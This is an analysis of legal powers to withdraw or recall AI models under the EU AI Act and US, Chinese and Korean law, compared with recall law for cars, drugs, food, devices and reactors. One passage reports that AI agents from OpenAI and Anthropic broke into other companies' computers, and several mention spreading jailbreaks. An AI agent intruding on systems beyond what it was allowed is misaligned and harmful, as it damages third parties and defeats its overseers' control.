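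The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, defines a withdrawal as any measure meant to stop a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall as any measure meant to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal therefore protects future customers, but reaching existing ones takes a recall. Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop supplying new customers resembled an EU withdrawal, while switching a model off for everyone would be a recall.

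Withdrawal and recall are harder to tell apart when a model runs on the provider's own servers. "Making available" includes supplying a model for use, and the provider arguably does that each time the model answers. A withdrawal might therefore cut off existing customers too, but a regulator that wants that result would be safer asking for a recall. If the weights have been published, much depends on the words "aiming to" in both definitions. A provider that closed its download page and asked other sites to delete their copies could say that it had carried out a recall, even if thousands of copies were still running.

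Both definitions refer only to systems, but the Act later applies the same terms to models, presumably with the same meanings.

### The firmest duty falls on the customer

The Act's strictest withdrawal rules apply to high-risk systems. Most of these are either systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification and recruitment, or safety components in products that need outside certification.

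Suppose a hospital buys emergency triage software that a smaller company built on a general-purpose model, and the nurses notice that it ranks women with chest pain too low. Under *Article 26* of the Commission's edition, a deployer with reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities, and "shall suspend the use of that system". The hospital cannot choose closer supervision instead. It doesn't need proof of a risk, only reason to think that one may exist. But the hospital suspends only its own use, and other hospitals keep using the software until they have reason to suspend it themselves or someone further up the supply chain acts.

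The software company's duty is in Article 20. A provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system breaches the Act must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Because having "reason to consider" is enough, the company cannot put off the duty by declining to reach a conclusion, a gap that Larkspur's clause B left open. The company still chooses the remedy, and if an update fixes the ranking, the software can stay on sale. Article 20 does not cover a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. For such a system, the national authority must require measures under Article 82.

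Neither Article 20 nor Article 26 binds the developer of the underlying model, unless it also sells the triage software.

Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed both from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems with the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using triage software that was launched in 2027 and never redesigned, and neither duty would apply.

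### National authorities must act on what they find

The Act uses "shall" for national regulators at each stage. Under *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the authority finds that the system breaches the Act, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must take its own provisional measures, such as banning sales in its country. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system involves a practice that the Act prohibits.

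This leaves the authority some discretion at the start, over what counts as "sufficient reason", and later over which remedy to demand. But it must act if it finds a breach, so an official who wanted to avoid a confrontation would have to avoid finding one.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*, a page on its website about the Act, gives August 2, 2026 as the date this procedure took effect. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, authorities have fewer breaches to look for at present. The most important rules that already apply are the outright prohibitions. On December 2, 2026, the Omnibus added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that weren't designed to produce such material, if they do so foreseeably and repeatably and lack reasonable safeguards. An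 image generator with a well-known jailbreak could fall under the ban, and a regulator that found it did would have to demand that it be corrected, withdrawn or recalled.

National authorities will rarely oversee the best-known chatbots. Since the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has had sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If the Office finds a breach, it must issue a decision and, where relevant, order the company to correct it within a reasonable period. It can enforce the order with daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. Before ordering a system removed from a country's market, it must notify that country's authority.

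The Commission can thus order a chatbot off the market. The Act gives the Commission what sounds like a weaker power over the model inside the chatbot, which other companies may be using through a programming interface.

### Article 93: a request with a fine behind it

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The article sets no threshold of harm and no deadline for these requests. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do significant harm across the EU.

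The text attaches no such condition to a withdrawal, although withdrawal is the more drastic remedy. A provider would no doubt argue that a withdrawal is "necessary" only if the evidence for it is at least as strong. EU law's general requirement of proportionality would support that argument.

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Once a provider has refused a written request, intention is easy to show. Article 93 gives the Commission a potestative power in Waddington's sense, since its request makes a refusal punishable.

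The request still falls short of an order. The Commission "may" impose the fine, so it could leave a refusal unpunished, and a company could choose to pay rather than comply. Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days of worldwide revenue. For a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, all of it from one model, the largest possible fine would equal about 55 days of EU sales. Suspending the model for two weeks would cost far less than the fine, but withdrawing it for six months would cost more than three times as much, so a company that considered only the money would refuse the longer withdrawal. The Commission would have to consider the duration of the breach when setting the fine, but Article 101 does not provide the daily penalties that the AI Office can impose in cases about AI systems.

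Collecting a fine also takes time. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The structured dialogue

Before making a request under Article 93, the AI Office "may initiate a structured dialogue" with the provider. This step is optional, so the Commission can skip it. If a dialogue takes place, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer another way to reduce the risk, such as adding stricter filters or limiting the most dangerous functions to vetted users. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

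A company facing a withdrawal can in this way bargain for a milder remedy. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the procedure to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Christoph thinks the procedure could work well if the first dialogues lead to substantial commitments, but that if they lead only to vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office is reluctant to confront them. The procedure also suits a regulator short of staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

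In an emergency, such as a spreading jailbreak, the Commission needs a faster option than negotiation, and it may have had one since August 2026.

### An emergency order, on uncertain legal ground

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is mostly procedural, covering matters such as how officials obtain access to a model's weights and how companies protect their trade secrets. But under Article 5(3), the Commission may "order interim measures", including preventing a model from being made available on the market, in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, which is a finding based on first appearances rather than a full investigation. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*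 gives August 10, 2026 as the regulation's date of entry into force.

This is an order, whereas Article 93 provides for a request. The order still requires an apparent breach, so a provider that followed every rule but released a dangerous model could argue that the power doesn't apply to it.

A company could also challenge the Commission's power to issue an interim order at all. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the AI Act that let it set the arrangements for evaluating models and the procedure for fines. The company's lawyers would argue that procedural rules cannot create a power to keep a product off the market when the Act itself provides only for requests. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, though the Commission could still fine the company for the underlying breach. These arguments might fail in court.

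The EU provisions compare as follows.

| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | Verb | Action | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | Must | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Reason to think normal use may present a risk | Must | Suspend its own use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
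| Article 79 | National authority | Finding that a risky system breaches the Act | Must | Demand correction, withdrawal or recall, then step in | August 2026 |
| Article 75c | AI Office | Finding that a system in its charge breaches the Act | Must, "where relevant" | Order the necessary measures | August 2026 |
| Article 93 | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | May | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | August 2026 |
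| Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | Commission | Urgent risk and an apparent breach | May | Order interim measures against a model's provider | August 2026 |

### How the Commission has used its powers so far

Providers of general-purpose models have had obligations under the Act since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that the Omnibus did not change the date enforcement starts, August 2, 2026. In an official answer, the Commission called technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and said it would use its formal powers where those talks were not enough.

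The AI Office used the mildest of these powers within weeks. On August 24 it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the news site Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine. Christoph puts the maximum at 1% of turnover, but Article 101 sets it at 3%, the same as for ignoring a request to withdraw a model.

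After several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' computers, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could, if necessary, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For models, this makes Article 93 sound stronger than it is, because under that article the Commission asks the provider to withdraw a model rather than withdrawing it directly.

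Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so it may not cover some laboratory accidents. In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for the full "escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

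### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers can sign to show how they meet the Act's requirements. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has not. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, each signatory writes a framework for keeping its models' systemic risks "acceptable". The signatory sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance and compares each model with them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories do this before major decisions, such as a release in the EU or a significant update, and must reduce any risk they find unacceptable.

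The chapter also covers models already in use. A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, commits to making them acceptable before proceeding. This can mean holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, depending on what is needed. The signatory then adds safeguards and reassesses the risk.

For Anthropic, this commitment partly replaces the duty that the company dropped from its own policy in February 2026. The Code's version has the same weakness, since the company decides what is acceptable and whether a milder measure is enough. But the AI Office can now ask for the assessment, run its own evaluation of the model and disagree with the company's conclusions.

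The Code is not law, and signing it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. But the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. It has also said that signatories can expect more trust and fewer questions than companies that have not signed.

### California and New York: plans and reports

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law but would have gone further on shutdowns than any law now in force in the state. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the means to shut it down promptly. The developer would also have had to write and follow a safety protocol that described in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a "full shutdown".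 A full shutdown would have covered the model and any modified versions under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

SB 1047 would have left each company to choose its own trigger for a shutdown, but required it to do so in advance and in writing, which would have given outsiders something to check. A separate clause would have barred developers from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

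Supporters of the bill, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the law should hold companies to safety promises they were already making voluntarily. Opponents feared that vague duties and the threat of lawsuits would discourage developers from publishing weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, which would exempt smaller but equally dangerous models, and ignored whether anyone was using the models in risky settings.

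California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), or SB 53, does not require developers to withdraw a model or to describe when they would shut one down. It has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company could meet these deadlines while leaving the model running.

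SB 53 can still make a withdrawal compulsory indirectly, because large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer wrote in its framework that it "will" replace a model it cannot make safe, and then kept the model online, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of that size. The developer can also amend its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, since a broad promise such as OpenAI's "containment actions" carries little risk of a penalty.

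New York narrowed its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to be more like California's law. The amended act requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027.

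### Proposals in the US Congress

The US government's June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 relied on export controls, which Congress did not write with chatbots in mind. Bills in Congress would create powers meant for AI, and they differ on who must prove what.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and bar them from deploying a system unless they do. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. A daily penalty addresses the problem with Article 101 because it grows for as long as a developer refuses, although at this rate the largest companies could afford to refuse for a long time.

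Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress and objected, among other things, that outside evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

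There is a reasonable case for involving a court. An official who can remove a product by letter might do so for political reasons or on thin evidence, and a judge would make the government show its evidence before customers lost the service. The word "imminent" is the bigger problem. If testers show that a model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a pathogen, but the remaining work takes six months, the danger is grave. Government lawyers might still struggle to call it imminent until somebody had started, and they might not know when that happened. A judge could also need days to weigh technical evidence about a jailbreak that is spreading by the hour. A law could avoid both problems and still involve a judge if it let the government suspend a model on its own authority for, say, 72 hours and required a court's approval after that.

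### China and South Korea

China's rules require providers to act quickly, mostly against content and users. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against people who use the service for illegal activities, and can suspend their access. It may keep the model running while it takes these steps. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

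South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, likewise leaves the decision to the government. The science minister may order a company to stop or correct a violation. The fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is very small relative to a large developer's revenue.

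## How recall law for other products divides duty from discretion

Legislators have written withdrawal rules for cars, medicines, food, household goods and nuclear reactors for decades, far longer than for AI. Most require the manufacturer to report a danger but leave the regulator to decide whether to order a remedy. Some require an official to take a product off the market, but usually only after that official has made a formal finding, and possibly no one can force the official to make one. Reactor licences come closest to a fixed trigger because they set measurable limits in advance.

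### Cars: a duty that begins with the maker's own decision

The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* requires a carmaker to notify the government, owners and dealers if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. Federal regulations give the carmaker five working days to report. It must then remedy the defect free of charge, and it normally chooses whether to repair the car, replace it or refund the buyer. Owners can keep driving until they get an appointment, so a car recall is often more like a software patch than a withdrawal.

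The maker's duty has the same weakness as Larkspur's clause B, because a company that never reaches a decision never triggers it. If a company is reluctant to act, the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate for itself. If NHTSA makes an initial decision that a safety defect exists, it must tell the maker at once, give its evidence and publish a notice. It must then let the maker and anyone else with an interest argue whether the defect exists. After that, NHTSA "may" make a final decision, and if it finds a defect it "shall" order the maker to notify owners and provide a remedy.

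A maker can contest the order in court, which might leave owners uninformed for years. The U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce* therefore allows NHTSA to order a provisional notice telling owners that the government has found a defect and that the maker disputes it.

### Medical devices and drugs: opposite rules for an emergency

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "may" order a warning to doctors and patients if a medical device presents an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. If a warning would not be enough, the agency "may", after a hearing, order a company to submit a plan for repair, replacement or refund.

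The agency has a duty to act in the most serious cases. If it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm to health, it "shall" order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it. The company gets a hearing within 10 days of the order, and the agency then cancels the order, leaves it in place or extends it to a recall. The agency cannot order a recall from individual patients, or from a hospital if removing the device would be more dangerous than keeping it, as might happen with a faulty ventilator when no spare is available.

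The FDA's own regulation on these orders says that the agency "may" issue one, and only after offering the company a chance to consult. A statute outranks a regulation, so the word "may" cannot remove the duty. But the wording suggests that the agency feels free to take its time making the finding.

For drugs, Congress assigned the duty and the discretion the opposite way. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the Secretary of Health and Human Services "shall" withdraw approval of a drug that evidence shows to be unsafe, but only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. If there is an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary "may" suspend approval immediately and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. An official must therefore act against a deadly device before hearing from the company, but can choose whether to do so with a deadly drug. One possible reason is that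 stopping a drug overnight can kill patients who depend on it.

The Secretary cannot delegate the emergency power over drugs. This makes one person accountable for a drastic step, but it also means the power is seldom used. Secretary Joseph Califano invoked it in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug. Under the same statute, the Secretary "shall" reinstate the approval if the facts later require it, a duty that few AI policies include.

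### When does an official "find" that a product is unsafe?

A dispute over antibiotics in animal feed shows that an agency's duty to withdraw a product can depend on the word "finds". In 1977 the FDA formally declared that low doses of penicillin and tetracyclines, which farmers fed to healthy animals to speed their growth, had not been shown to be safe. It proposed to withdraw approval but never held hearings. The statute said that the Secretary "shall, after due notice and opportunity for hearing", withdraw approval "if the Secretary finds" that a drug is not shown to be safe. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and others sued to make the agency proceed with the withdrawal.

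They argued that the 1977 declaration was a finding, which obliged the agency to hold a hearing and then withdraw the drugs unless it changed its conclusion as a result. The government replied that the agency could make a finding only as the result of a hearing. As the FDA Law Blog explains, the government read "shall" as requiring the agency to act after a hearing went against the drugs, but leaving it free to decide whether to hold one.

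The government won on appeal. According to Justia's summary of *NRDC v. US FDA* (2014), the duty to withdraw arises only after a final determination, and the agency has discretion to start or drop the proceedings. The court also accepted that the FDA could reasonably prefer gentler ways to reduce antibiotic use, chiefly asking companies to relabel their products. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, considers the case alongside *Heckler v. Chaney*, a Supreme Court precedent under which courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

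Chief Judge Katzmann (2014) dissented. He agreed that the sentence was ambiguous, but pointed out that the FDA must refuse a new drug that has not been shown to be safe. He saw no reason why Congress would control approval so strictly and then let the agency leave the same drug on sale "no matter how terrifyingly unsafe" it proved to be. Congress had written "may" elsewhere in the statute where it wanted to give the agency a choice. Katzmann answered the complaint that hearings took too long by noting that the agency had by then put off starting them for 37 years.

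The dissent explains the law's purpose better, but anyone drafting a rule has to plan for the majority's reading. A statute under which a regulator "shall order the withdrawal of a model if it finds an unacceptable risk" would let the regulator avoid its duty in the same way. It could publish a report calling the model dangerous and never open the proceeding that leads to a finding. To prevent this, the drafter could require the regulator to open a proceeding within, say, 10 days of any preliminary conclusion that the risk is unacceptable, and to finish by a fixed date.

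### Food: an offer before an order

Under another part of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA's power over food moves from duty to discretion and back. The power applies when the agency determines that a food is probably contaminated, or lacks a required allergen warning, and will cause death or serious harm to health. The agency must first give the company a chance to stop distributing the food and recall it. If the company refuses, or does not act in the time and manner the agency prescribes, the agency may order it to stop distribution and alert everyone who handles the food.

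The company is then entitled to a hearing within two days. If the FDA still thinks the food must come off the market, it "shall, as appropriate," require a recall or other action. Only the FDA's commissioner can order or cancel a recall. The agency may limit the order to certain regions if that would not endanger the public.

A food company ordered to recall a product can contest the evidence at a hearing within two days of the order. A similar hearing for AI developers would answer the objection that, under emergency powers, a company could lose its main product for weeks because of an official's mistaken suspicion.

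### Household goods: who may pick the remedy

US law on consumer goods uses a stricter reporting trigger than the law on cars. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. This duty applies even if the company doesn't believe the conclusion. A heater company that has received a dozen credible reports of fires must inform the Commission, however confident its engineers are in the design.

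The Consumer Product Safety Commission has discretion to order a company to stop distribution, warn the public or provide a repair, replacement or refund, generally after a hearing. Until 2008 the company chose among repair, replacement and refund. Congress then gave that choice to the Commission. The Commission can also revise a plan that isn't working, and it must consider whether a repair changes what the product was meant to do. In an emergency it can ask a court to declare a product imminently hazardous, and the court may order a recall.

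Deciding whether a defect is a substantial hazard ordinarily means weighing the pattern of the defect, the number of products sold and the severity of the risk. But Congress also let the Commission declare by rule that the presence or absence of a particular feature automatically counts as a substantial hazard. The Commission has done so for hand-held hair dryers without protection against electrocution in water. The feature must be readily observable, an effective voluntary standard must already cover it, and most of the industry must comply with that standard, so the Commission can make such a rule only after the industry has largely solved the problem.

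Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. The AI Act uses much the same terms for high-risk systems. In a recall under the product safety regulation, consumers can normally choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

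The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 gives national authorities a firmer duty. They must ensure that a product presenting a serious risk is withdrawn or recalled if no other effective means would eliminate the risk. Anthropic's 2024 policy was similar in that it required the company to replace a model only if milder measures failed. Under the EU rule, however, a public authority decides whether milder measures are enough, rather than the company that would lose the sales.

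### Reactors: a number, a clock and a way out

A US reactor licence includes technical specifications, which are limits that the operator proposes on the basis of its own safety analysis and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves. They bind the operator once they are part of the licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* attaches different consequences to different breaches:

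- If an important variable such as pressure exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, and it may not restart without the NRC's authorisation.
- If essential equipment falls below the level needed for safe operation, the operator must shut down or follow a remedy listed in the specifications.
- If an automatic protection system doesn't work as required, the operator must take appropriate action, which "may include" a shutdown.

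The operator must set the automatic systems to correct a problem before it reaches the safety limit. The strictest duty therefore applies only after earlier measures have failed.

*Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback* (Mann, 2021), a proposal from an industry task force, quotes a standard clause that applies when an equipment limit is not met and no listed remedy is available. The operator of a pressurised-water reactor must start the shutdown within one hour, reach hot standby within seven, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. The operator can stop the shutdown if staff complete the repair in the meantime. In a review of ten years of reports, the task force counted 52 immediate shutdowns under the specifications in about 1,000 reactor-years, or roughly one per reactor every 19 years. Operators completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under the standard clause.

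A compulsory shutdown can also increase the danger, because shutting down puts demands on the same backup equipment that may have failed. After an incident at the McGuire plant in 1982, NRC's *Issue 59* considered a reactor that had lost two backup cooling systems. It compared shutting down at once with running for another day while staff repaired them. Either course could lead to a loss of the main water supply, and the reactor would then need the missing backups. The estimated chance of that loss was 0.0025 for a shutdown and 0.0016 for another day at full power, based on a rate of about 0.58 losses a year (0.58 ÷ 365).

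On those figures, running the reactor during a one-day repair was safer than shutting it down immediately, with an estimated 2.2 core-damage events per million reactor-years against 3.5. For a two-day repair, the estimate for continued running rose to 4.3, which made shutting down safer. The break-even point is a little over a day and a half. The NRC stressed that the result depended heavily on uncertain inputs, so the exact break-even point means little, but the comparison shows why the best deadline depends on how long the repair will take.

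US reactor law allows discretion through exceptions. In an emergency, operators may depart from the specifications on their own judgment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to define in detail when they could do so, reasoning that this would defeat the purpose of a rule meant for unforeseen situations. The NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion* explains that its staff can also choose not to enforce a requirement that would cause an unnecessary disturbance to the plant. Mann's task force wanted to go further and allow operators 24 hours before they had to begin an unplanned shutdown, as long as they assessed and managed the risk. In later talks, the NRC's list of changes to the proposal included a written record of why continued operation was acceptable.

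| Product | Trigger | Must act | May act | Who chooses the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars | Safety defect | Maker, once it decides in good faith; NHTSA, after a final decision | NHTSA, in reaching that decision | Maker |
| US medical devices | Reasonable probability of death or serious harm | FDA, before a hearing | FDA, for lesser risks | FDA for a stop order; usually the company for repair, replacement or refund |
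| US drugs | Evidence that the drug is unsafe | Secretary, after a hearing | Secretary, at once, for an imminent hazard | Statute: withdrawal or suspension |
| US food | Probable contamination that will cause serious harm | FDA, to offer a voluntary recall | FDA, to order a stop if the company refuses | FDA |
| US consumer goods | Information that supports a finding of hazard | Company, to report | Commission, to order a remedy | Commission |
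| EU consumer goods | Serious risk with no other effective remedy | National authority | Authority, for lesser risks | Authority; consumers choose repair, replacement or refund |
| US reactors | Breach of a limit in the licence | Operator | Operator, to depart from the rule in an emergency | Licence |

### Why most recalls are voluntary in form

Regulators very rarely have to order a recall. NHTSA counted more than a thousand safety recalls in 2024, and manufacturers filed almost all of them without a final order. The FDA gained the power to order food recalls in January 2011 and issued its first order in April 2018, against a company that had refused to recall kratom products contaminated with salmonella. Medtech Insight's *FDA's Present Authority To Require Post-Market Corrective Action* calls the mandatory recall of medical devices "rarely used".

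The word "voluntary" is misleading when applied to recalls. A carmaker that has identified a safety defect must by law recall the cars, even without an order. A food company that the FDA invites to recall a product voluntarily knows that the agency may order a recall if it declines. Acting before an order gives the company more say over the timing, the wording of the announcement and often the remedy, and it spares the agency a hearing.

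The threat of an ordered recall is more effective when the company thinks an order is likely. Suppose a voluntary recall would cost $10 million and an ordered one $30 million, including fines and bad publicity. Contesting the case would cost $2 million in legal fees, but the company would earn $5 million from sales in the meantime. If the chance of an order is *p*, the expected cost of fighting is 30*p* + 2 − 5 million dollars, so a voluntary recall is cheaper only if *p* is above about 43%. A slow procedure weakens the threat because it makes an order less likely and gives the company more time to sell.

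In 2023 the airbag supplier ARC Automotive refused NHTSA's request to recall tens of millions of inflators that could rupture. NHTSA published an initial decision that September, and a year later it still had not made a final one. The antibiotics case is worse, because the FDA had left its own proposal untouched for decades. Companies therefore had little to fear from the agency, and it could not demand much when it finally asked them to change their labels.

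The number of recall orders alone is a poor measure of a regulator's influence. For food, the U.S. Code requires the government to publish more useful figures each year: how many companies it formally offered the chance of a voluntary recall, how many did not comply, and how many orders followed. If the European Commission published the same figures for its requests to AI developers, outsiders could tell whether a year without a forced withdrawal meant that companies had cooperated or that the Commission had made no requests.

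### Cruise: one accident, two procedures

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the taxi start pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. The case is unusually close to AI model withdrawal because the fault was in software the company could change remotely.

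Cruise needed California's permission to run cars without a human driver. On October 24 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits immediately and indefinitely, though Cruise could still test its cars with a human driver on board. The department judged that the cars were not safe for public operation and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise and the department disagreed about whether the company had shown officials the footage of the dragging at an early meeting. On October 26 Cruise voluntarily paused driverless operations in the rest of the country.

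In early November, Cruise told NHTSA that the software contained a safety defect and recalled 950 vehicles under federal law. The remedy was an update that would keep a car stationary after this kind of crash. Cruise installed it on the cars it was still testing with human drivers and promised to install it on the others before they carried passengers again. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October but had not ordered a recall, so the recall was voluntary in form.

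The recall took no cars off the road, because the suspension and the company's own pause had already removed them. The update did not restore Cruise's permits either. The recall addressed one identified fault, but California also had to decide whether it could trust the company to operate without drivers, and a software fix could not settle that question. In 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the accident.

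California would probably have had to wait for Cruise's engineers if it had needed to prove a specific software defect before suspending the permits. With a recall as the only procedure, the taxis could have stayed in service until the company or NHTSA identified the defect. An AI law modelled on the Cruise case would let the regulator quickly suspend a model on evidence of danger or deception, and would separately require the developer to identify and report the fault.

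### How far the analogy holds for a hosted model

Much of recall law concerns tracing owners and persuading them to respond, which a company that hosts its own model rarely needs to do. But a remote fix still needs checking. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add safeguards to its Autopilot driver-assistance system, mostly through remote updates. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

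The duty to report arguably matters more when repairs are easy. A developer can change a model overnight without telling anyone that it had a dangerous fault, whereas a carmaker can't recall a million cars in secret. Customers might never learn to look for past misuse, and competitors might leave the same fault in their own models. Cruise had to file its recall even though its driverless fleet was parked. The reporting trigger for consumer goods would suit AI better than the one for cars, since it doesn't depend on the company reaching a decision. The analogy to physical recalls works better for downloaded weights, since users hold their own copies.

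Another difference is that a model's defects depend on what the user asks, but the Cruise fault also appeared only under rare conditions. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles, yet it recalled every car because they all ran the same software. A developer could likewise treat a jailbreak as a fault in the model even if very few users found it. Cruise's method of estimating the risk would not carry over, because attackers, unlike pedestrians, search for ways to make the software fail, and a single forum post can make a rare failure common within an hour.

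The harm also usually requires someone to misuse the model, so a developer might blame the user. Device law partly allows that defence. The FDA can order a repair, replacement or refund only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone else's careless use did not cause the risk. But it must stop distribution of a device that may well kill people, even if careless use is the cause. An AI statute could likewise make fault relevant to who has to pay, but not to whether a model is suspended.

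The hardest problem is the lack of an agreed test for whether a model is defective. An inspector can test peanut butter for salmonella, and although the FDA can order a recall without a confirming test, its annual report must describe any case where it did. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can declare certain product features hazardous, but that method is also unavailable for models until developers share an effective standard and mostly follow it.

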